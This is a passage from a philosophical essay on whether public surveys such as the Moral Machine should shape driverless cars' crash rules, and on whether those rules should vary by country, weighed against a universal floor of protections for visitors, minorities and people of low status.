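Jaques raises a different objection, which would apply even to common crashes. An algorithm, she writes, "isn't a person, it's a policy", so we should ask what kind of world the rule would create. She imagines a supermarket car park where every car swerves away from children and towards the elderly. Children could run about safely, but old people would be too afraid to go shopping.

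The same test counts against other rules that look reasonable in a single case. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the street, everyone would be safer walking in the street. If cars gave no protection to jaywalkers, the rule would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. Jaques would rather change the situation with guardrails, better crossings and clear sightlines. For the cases that remain, she suggests the right rule may involve chance.

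The car park example is exaggerated, because cars there move slowly and can almost always stop, so a rule for unavoidable crashes would rarely apply. But the point about patterns still holds. Suppose that 100 crashes a year force a choice between one child and one elderly person. If cars ignore age, about 50 children and 50 elderly people die. If cars always spare the child, all 100 people killed are elderly. The rule doubles the number of elderly deaths in these crashes, an effect people don't see when they judge one picture at a time.

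Bigman and Gray's results on age suggest that people answer differently when they think about policy. This supports Jaques's diagnosis, but it is also a reason to ask the public better questions. Jaques wonders whether someone could make a game about policies that is as fun as the Moral Machine.

### What each argument supports

The arguments do much more for the modest uses of public answers than for the ambitious one.

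| Use of the answers | Arguments that support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Information for officials | Legitimacy and acceptance | Officials need to know how the questions shaped the answers |
| Test of whether people will accept a rule | Acceptance | A prejudiced public could block a fair rule |
| Tie-break between permissible rules | Expert disagreement and legitimacy | Somebody has to decide which rules are permissible |
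| Source of the rule | Collective accuracy, if people's errors are independent | Every objection above applies |

A relativist of Pölzler's kind needs less argument to accept the last row, where a survey is the source of the rule, because on that view the majority's belief helps to make the rule right. Anyone else who accepts it has to show that most people judge these cases well, and needs evidence other than the survey to do so.

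### Screening the answers and testing them against theories

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane reject both extremes and propose a procedure that they call *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*. It adapts an idea of John Rawls, who thought we should adjust our judgements about cases and our general principles until they fit together. In Rawls's version, one person usually does this alone. Here the judgements come from the public, and the aim is a policy rather than a complete moral theory:

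1. Collect the public's judgements and screen them. Remove answers that depend on wording, order or mood, check that the sample represents the population, and where possible compare what people say with what they do.
2. Have a group of open-minded deliberators, such as policymakers, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public, compare the remaining judgements with the leading ethical theories.
3. Reject a judgement that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. Give a judgement more weight if several theories support it.
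4. Once the cars are on the road, audit what they actually do.

The approach has spread beyond cars. Savulescu and Sumytra Menon lead a national research programme in Singapore that is named after the procedure and covers artificial intelligence, pandemics and medicine, according to a job announcement that Bauer (2026) posted in June.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane apply the procedure to the Moral Machine and conclude that its data are fairly robust. That seems too generous. They rely partly on the size of the sample, but a large sample doesn't correct for who chose to take part. They also say that people answered alike whether they used the pictures or read the descriptions, although Awad's team found stronger preferences among those who opened the descriptions. And they don't discuss what happens when people can choose equal treatment, which is the kind of change in presentation their first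 step should examine.

Utilitarians support the preference for saving more people, and so do contractualists, who choose rules from behind the veil of ignorance. A strict Kantian might toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five, but only two of 109 participants would do so in a study of intensive care that the paper cites.

The preference for sparing the young has weaker support. It only partly passes the screening, because people forced to choose favour the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's respondents preferred equal treatment as a policy. The theories also disagree. A Kantian view based on equal dignity, like the German ban on using personal features, rejects any use of age, while utilitarians favour the young because they have more life ahead of them.

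Contractualists probably agree when the age gap is large. Suppose you are equally likely to be a child with 70 years left or an elderly person with ten, and only one can live. Your chance of survival is 50% under any rule, but your expected future is 35 years if the car spares the child, five if it spares the elderly person and 20 if it tosses a coin. If the two people had 41 and 40 years left, the figures would be 20.5, 20 and 20.25, and gaining a quarter of a year over the coin toss would hardly justify giving the two people unequal chances. Participants in the intensive care study similarly favoured the patient who would live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when the difference was as small as 40 years against 41.

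Savulescu's *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* discusses another reason to favour the young, Harris's *fair innings* argument that society should try to give everyone a reasonable lifespan. Harris first put this at around 70 years. That would favour a ten-year-old over an 80-year-old, but it gives no clear reason to prefer a 20-year-old to a 40-year-old.

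The theories therefore support at most a rule for large differences in age, which is narrower than the general preference the Moral Machine measured. The procedure does not specify what to do when some theories support a popular judgement and others reject it. It leaves the matter to further deliberation, and a legislature could reasonably decide either way.

The paper doesn't apply the procedure to the preference for **sparing people of high status**, but the result is fairly clear. The preference fails the screening because people favoured equal treatment when visitors could set a slider and when Bigman and Gray's respondents could ask the car to ignore status. Kantians reject it because it denies people's equal standing. Contractualists have little reason to accept it, since someone who might be either the executive or the homeless person has the same chance of surviving under a coin toss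 as under a rule that favours the executive.

The utilitarian answer is less straightforward. Homeless people tend to die younger, so a crude count of future years would favour the executive. But a utilitarian also has to count the fear such a rule would cause among poor pedestrians and the mistakes of software that guesses people's wealth from their clothes. These harms are probably enough to reject the rule. The verdict depends on them, which is a little uncomfortable and a good reason not to rely on one theory alone.

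Consulting several theories creates its own problem, because somebody has to choose them. If a deliberator listed two versions of utilitarianism separately, a judgement that both supported would seem to have wider backing, much as near-duplicate options can distort a vote. The choice of theories also determines how much influence the public has. Where the theories agree, they override public opinion, so in practice the procedure uses carefully screened public answers only to break ties.

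## Whether the machine's choices should vary by culture

If screened public answers may be used to choose between acceptable rules, two countries can choose different rules. People in one country might want cars to give extra weight to protecting children in a crash, while people in another want cars to ignore age. A carmaker that sells in both countries has to decide whether to install the same software in all its cars.

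### Different values or different circumstances

People in different countries can appear to disagree morally even when they share the same values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism explains that their verdicts can differ because they live in different conditions or hold different beliefs about those conditions. For example, someone might judge polygamy right in one society and wrong in another purely because its consequences differ. This isn't relativism, since both judgements could be true for everybody.

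The Moral Machine experiment found that people in countries with a weaker rule of law were more forgiving of pedestrians who cross illegally. Local road conditions may explain the difference. Where signals are broken or drivers ignore them, waiting for the signal may be no safer than crossing without it, and it would be harsh to blame anyone for not waiting. The survey's pictures did not show how safe the legal option was, so respondents may have assumed whatever is normal at home.

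Suppose people in two countries agree that a car may give less protection to pedestrians who cross illegally only if they could have crossed safely nearby. In the first country, 90% of illegal crossings happen near a safe crossing, while in the second only 20% do. The table shows how often each rule would treat an illegal crosser wrongly by the countries' shared standard.

| Rule | Wrong in the first country | Wrong in the second country |
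|---|---|---|
| Less protection for all illegal crossers | 10% | 80% |
| Full protection for all illegal crossers | 90% | 20% |
| Less protection in the first country, full protection in the second | 10% | 20% |
| Less protection only near a safe crossing | 0% | 0% |

Local rules work better than either of the crude universal ones, but a universal rule that mentions the circumstance works best. It also treats pedestrians according to the road they are on rather than the country they are in. Researchers could find out which kind of difference a survey has measured by describing the same crossing in detail to people in both countries. If the gap in their answers disappears, the countries differed in their circumstances. If it remains, they probably differ in their values.

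In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), several experts wanted driverless cars to adapt to local customs, such as who yields to whom. One insisted that the cars obey the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it. Both views fit the same aim of avoiding collisions. Yielding as local drivers expect helps avoid them, just as driving on the left does in Britain.

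Differences over age are harder to explain this way. Awad and colleagues linked them to respect for older members of the community, which looks like a real difference in values. There are four main positions on what a machine should do about such differences.

### One rule everywhere

The case for a single rule starts from the premise that a life is worth as much in one country as in another. If so, it seems wrong for a car to treat the same person differently on either side of a border. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that a region's Moral Machine answers presumably reflect its culture, whereas people designing a machine to be moral would want to know whether it is. Designers who copied those answers would build the region's biases into the cars.

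The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends the kind of universalism this position needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she follows Aristotle in arguing that there is one correct understanding of the human good, because people everywhere have to deal with things like fear, bodily appetites and the sharing of resources. She argues that this understanding gives us a basis for criticising any society's traditions. But she concedes that there may sometimes be several correct ways to live well in one of these areas, and that which is right may depend on a community's practices.

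Someone who believes in universal moral truths can also believe that a car may permissibly give a child's life either one and a half or two and a half times as much weight as an adult's. In that case, universal truth does not require a uniform rule, and the argument for one needs another basis, such as fairness to people who travel.

### Local rules throughout

Gilbert Harman's relativism is the most direct philosophical support for letting each society set its own rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, telling people they ought to do something implies that they have reasons that could motivate them to do it, and people usually have such reasons only because they have implicitly agreed with others about how to behave. The same act can therefore be right relative to one group's agreement and wrong relative to another's.

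*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on metaphysical claims. It treats appropriate behaviour as heavily dependent on culture and notes that people from different cultures may disagree about whether a car should save one young person or three older ones.

An obvious objection to Harman is that the strong often dictate the terms of an agreement. When a few people hold great power, it may be prudent for the rest to go along, but it isn't clear that their agreement gives those terms any moral authority. Relativists also have to account for dissidents who challenge their society's fundamental standards. If those standards determine what is right in that society, the dissidents seem to be wrong by definition.

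### Local rules above a universal floor

A *universal floor* is a set of protections that hold everywhere, whatever local opinion says. Countries are free to differ above it.

David Wong's version of relativism supports this arrangement. Wong thinks that more than one morality can be true, but that human nature limits which ones can be, since any adequate morality has to promote cooperation and let individuals flourish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the true moralities often share values such as individual rights and social utility but rank them differently. In surveys about cars and trolleys, countries similarly shared most preferences but differed in how strongly they held them.

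Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, gives a political argument for a minimum standard. He asks which societies a liberal country should tolerate, which for him means accepting them as equal members of international society as well as not pressuring them to change. He includes some societies that are not liberal, which he calls *decent* peoples. They must be peaceful, guarantee basic human rights for everyone, and consult all groups when making decisions. Rawls thought liberal democracy was superior, but he feared that treating decent societies with contempt would cause resentment and make them less likely to reform.

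Gabriel applies similar ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. He finds it appealing to align a system with the principles of justice that its society endorses, but gives three reasons why this may not be enough. Some societies support oppressive practices, decent societies with different principles can still come into conflict, and an advanced AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide by country. The last reason applies less to cars, whose software could change settings at a border.

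Gabriel suggests human rights as common ground but admits a trade-off. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to particular goods give designers more guidance but have less support. Crash rules are among the decisions left open, because a right not to be killed doesn't determine whom a car should hit when it must hit somebody.

### A rule chosen by each user

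The ethical knob of Contissa and colleagues lets each passenger decide. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) groups personalising a model with adapting it to a culture, since both steer it towards somebody's values. The philosophical counterpart of personalisation is subjectivism, which makes moral truth relative to each individual instead of each society. Under subjectivism, nobody has to decide which group a person belongs to, but a morality no longer has authority over more than one person.

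Letting users choose is attractive when they bear most of the consequences. If someone asks a chatbot how to divide their time between work and their parents, it makes sense for the answer to reflect their priorities. The chatbot can also challenge the user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that models should point out conflicts between values and revise their answers for good reasons rather than under pressure. In a car crash, however, the user's setting can kill somebody else, and there is no time for a conversation. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) accepts that some decisions, such as a shared safety policy, cannot preserve every disagreement indefinitely, and a rule for a public road seems to be one of those decisions.

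### What pluralistic AI can do in a crash

Researchers on *pluralistic alignment* try to build AI systems that reflect many people's values instead of one average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways to do this:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question.
- A *steerable* model adopts whichever perspective it is given, such as that of a country or a user.
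- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as people in some population do.

A car can't present several answers, because it can't both swerve and stay on course. It could match the distribution of public preferences, sparing the child in 70% of crashes if 70% of the country would, but Sorensen and colleagues point out that randomness is undesirable when a system's behaviour needs tight control. The remaining option is to steer the car's choices toward a particular perspective, and they note that somebody has to decide which perspectives are acceptable. This leads back to local or user-chosen rules, probably with a minimum standard.

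The technical work can't settle which to choose. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), representing people's differences does not determine what a system should do with them. The paper recommends that researchers report what a system rules out, who decided this, and whether the restriction suppresses some populations more than others. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence rather than the final standard, and calls for a procedure that separates legitimate pluralism from preventable harm.

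### Self-government and imposed values

Local rules let more people live under a rule they accept, but how many more depends on how countries differ. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 75% of people in the first and 40% in the second want cars to consider age. If each country follows its majority, 75% of people in the first and 60% in the second get the rule they want, an average of 67.5%. If cars consider age in both countries, the average is 57.5%. Local rules therefore give ten more people in every hundred the rule they want, though about a third still live under one they reject.

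But most measured differences between countries are differences in the strength of a preference rather than reversals like this one, so local rules would mainly affect trade-offs, such as whether to spare one child or two adults.

Self-government is also about who decides. A foreign company that takes a country's preferences from a website and builds them into its cars is not letting that country govern itself. The country's legislature might prefer an international rule, or might think the website's visitors were wrong. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes the related point that the legitimacy of global principles for AI depends on first recognising people's right to speak about and influence them. So self-government is a good reason to let each country decide how machines should choose there, rather than automatically applying its own survey average.

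The fear of imposing one culture's values is well founded. Dao-Sy and colleagues argue that a language model's default is closest to one population's preferences, and that the countries furthest from it generally have the least data, computing power and access to correct it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that a large AI system based on a single moral doctrine will reproduce one culture's dominance on a large scale. It also says that pluralism does not require complete relativism, and that designers cannot avoid making a moral choice when values are fundamentally opposed.

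The fear of imposing one culture's values on others can't justify rejecting all universal moral rules, because it relies on one. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that there is no way to show that one culture's values are better than another's. Some people infer that no culture should impose its values, but that is itself a moral rule for every culture. If all moral truths were local, a country whose traditions approved of imposing rules on its neighbours would be doing nothing wrong by its own standards. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong accepts at least one universal protection.

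### A car crosses a border

*Finding differences in perspectives between designers and engineers* (2023) discusses Wärnestål's question of whether a car should behave differently as soon as it enters a country with different views. Suppose the car's software gives a child's death 2.5 times the weight of an adult's in the first country and 1.5 times in the second. The car's choice would then differ between the countries only when there are between 1.5 and 2.5 adults for every child, such as when it must hit either one child or two adults.

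Supporters of local rules have to say whether a car should follow the rules of the place it is in or the place it comes from. If cars kept the rules of their home countries, two cars on the same street could make opposite choices, and some pedestrians would be subject to a rule their own legislature had not approved. It is better for cars to follow the rules of the place they are in, as they do with speed limits. Letting users choose the setting would cause the same problem as home-country rules, but on every street.

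A universalist will object that a child is still the same child after crossing a border. That is true, but speed limits and ambulance services also change at borders, and they probably affect her chance of survival much more than differences in how machines choose. We don't usually think these differences deny anyone's equal worth. The comparison is imperfect, however, because setting a speed limit does not involve choosing between her and somebody else.

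Age also differs from most personal features because everyone who grows old was once young. A rule that favours children can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives. Suppose that in a country that ignores age, a person's risk of dying in one of these crashes is five in a million in each half of life. In a country that favours the young, the risk is two in a million in the first half and eight in a million in the second. Lifelong residents of either country face a total risk of ten in a million.

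| Where the person lives | First half of life | Second half | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always where cars ignore age | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Always where cars favour the young | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Moves from the first country to the second | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Moves from the second country to the first | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The rule disadvantages people who move from the first country to the second, or who are already old when the second country adopts it, because they never had the benefit. A single worldwide rule would remove the unfairness to migrants, but not to people who are already old when it is adopted. The disadvantage is small, and countries rarely compensate migrants for much larger differences in schools or pensions, so this seems a weak reason to forbid local rules on age.

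If every country must meet a minimum standard, the answer depends on how strict that standard is. If every country adopted the German ban on personal features, neither weight would be allowed and the border would make no difference. Rawls's shorter list of rights requires only *formal equality*, meaning that similar cases are treated alike, and either country could meet that requirement by applying its own weight consistently.

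### A country favours people of high status

If a country's answers favour executives over homeless people, anyone who supports local rules in every case has to accept a car that kills the homeless person. This is probably the position's most serious drawback. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) notes that choices based on personal features conflict with the norm of equal treatment in documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

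A minimum standard that clearly rules this out is surprisingly hard to write, because a country could claim to satisfy formal equality by saying that executives and homeless people are not similar cases. Rawls's other conditions do more to rule it out. He requires security for all members of society, and consultation through bodies that look after everyone's important interests. A website visited mainly by well-off people does not meet the consultation condition, because it leaves out the homeless.

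A more recent proposal has a bigger gap, because it doesn't rule out ranking people by status. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should have a non-negotiable floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for cultural differences above it. They reply to the charge that this floor is itself Western by saying that each requirement can be checked against something other than public opinion, such as the facts or the results of following advice. But a car could meet all four requirements and still favor executives in a crash, if it identified them accurately and applied a published rule consistently. Kazeev and Phan would surely reject such a car, since they object to systems that reproduce a population's misogyny, but their four requirements don't explain why. A floor for crash rules therefore needs an explicit protection against ranking people by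 status, and that protection has to rest on a moral argument.

Another way to resist the rule is to *debunk* the preference, by showing that its cause gives us no reason to trust it. The Moral Machine experiment found that the preference for sparing high-status people was stronger in more unequal countries. This correlation doesn't debunk the preference on its own, because every moral view has some cause. People in equal countries may ignore status because they grew up among equals, and nobody thinks this discredits their view. A debunker has to show that inequality would have produced the preference whether or not the preference was justified.

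Respondents' self-interest is one such cause. Suppose high-status people are 20% of a country but 60% of its respondents, and that they spare the executive in 75% of choices while everybody else does so in 50%. The executive is then spared in 65% of the survey's choices. Weighting the answers to match the population reduces this to 55%, so two-thirds of the apparent preference above 50% came from having too many high-status respondents.

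Weighting would not help if poor people had adapted to their position. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had hard lives and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation and ask for less than they deserve. A homeless respondent who thinks the executive should live may have adapted in this way. Kazeev and Phan apply a similar idea to corruption. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. In a European survey, 68% agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions, and warn that an AI that copied them would help keep those institutions in place. Similarly, a car that spared executives would make rich people physically safer, on top of the advantages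 they already have.

But people can also learn something from living with weak institutions. Those who live with broken traffic signals may forgive jaywalkers because they understand why people cross illegally. That explanation makes their leniency more credible, whereas a preference for executives becomes less credible once we learn that it came from executives.

Debunking public answers also undermines only the claim that they are evidence of what is right. If people have a right to decide their own country's rules, they don't lose it because their opinions have disreputable causes, just as they don't lose their votes. We therefore need the floor to stop a majority that sincerely wants cars to favour executives. The floor doesn't require other countries to punish that majority, but a foreign carmaker isn't obliged to write the software just because governments tolerate each other's rules.

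### A visitor dies under a rule her country rejects

A 70-year-old tourist from a country that bars cars from considering age visits one where cars favour the young. A car there spares a local boy and kills her.

Under a single worldwide rule, she would have faced the same treatment at home as abroad. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because if the rule favours the young, people in her country would be subject to a rule they reject all the time, rather than only when they go on holiday.

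A supporter of local rules can reply that visitors accept local law when they enter a country. This is reasonable for speed limits, but few tourists would know a country's crash rule, and refugees often have little choice about where they go. Harman's view also bases moral authority on an agreement, so it offers the weakest justification to a visitor who dies under the rule, because she never took part in that agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong once proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. He was discussing toleration between societies, but the test is just as hard to pass here, because the visitor does not share the values behind the rule.

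The car can't solve this by applying her country's rule. It would have to identify her nationality, and the boy's country has a different rule for him. Using her country's rule would also make nationality a factor in who lives, which is harder to defend than age.

A floor would guarantee her the same protection as residents, so a car could not count her life for less because she was foreign. It would not have saved her if the rules above the floor let cars weigh lives by age. Officials could truthfully tell her family that the car treated her as it would have treated a local woman of 70. I suspect most families would find that inadequate, but user-chosen rules would offer them even less, because her death might then depend on a stranger's settings.

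### Minorities inside a country

Most people who die under a rule they reject will be in their own country. If 75% of a country's 50 million people support its rule, 12.5 million do not, far more than the number of visitors on an ordinary day. Unlike tourists, these people can vote and campaign against the rule, but that does little for a minority that always loses.

A country is also not the same as a culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people belong to many groups at once, including nations, religions and ethnic groups, and that there is no objective way to determine which group's values have authority over them. If local rules are meant to respect culture, it is unclear why they should follow national borders. A region could have its own rule, but a car cannot apply a different one to each religious group on the same crossing. Countries are a practical choice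 because they have legislatures and courts, but this justifies local rules as a form of self-government much better than as respect for culture.

National averages can hide strong opposition. Dao-Sy and colleagues describe a panel in which three age groups are mildly in favour of something and one is strongly against it. If their leanings are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.9, the average is still positive, at 0.075, so the machine does what the fourth group rejects. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise criticises training models on average preferences because this obscures legitimate differences between groups. Replacing the survey with a language model could make the problem worse. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, audited more than 20 Chinese and Western models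 and found that they systematically under-represent younger people.

Rawls gives dissenters some protection. Officials in a decent society must listen to objections and answer them on their merits, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* notes that the government must also support the right to emigrate. But Rawls's imaginary decent country, Kazanistan, allows only Muslims to hold high office. Audard reports that some critics think he permits too many limits on individual rights, while relativists such as John Gray think he extends liberal ideas to the whole world. The first criticism is more serious for crash rules, because a right to emigrate doesn't protect a pedestrian in a crash.

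*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's collective constitution, which it says cannot balance democracy with minority rights. It argues that protecting minorities is one of the main jobs of constitutional law, and that a model will tend to produce majority views unless society decides to protect others. A floor for crash rules has the same job, so it needs to protect the homeless person on the crossing from a national majority as well as from foreign companies. If it is designed only to stop foreign companies from imposing their values, it might let a national majority impose its own.
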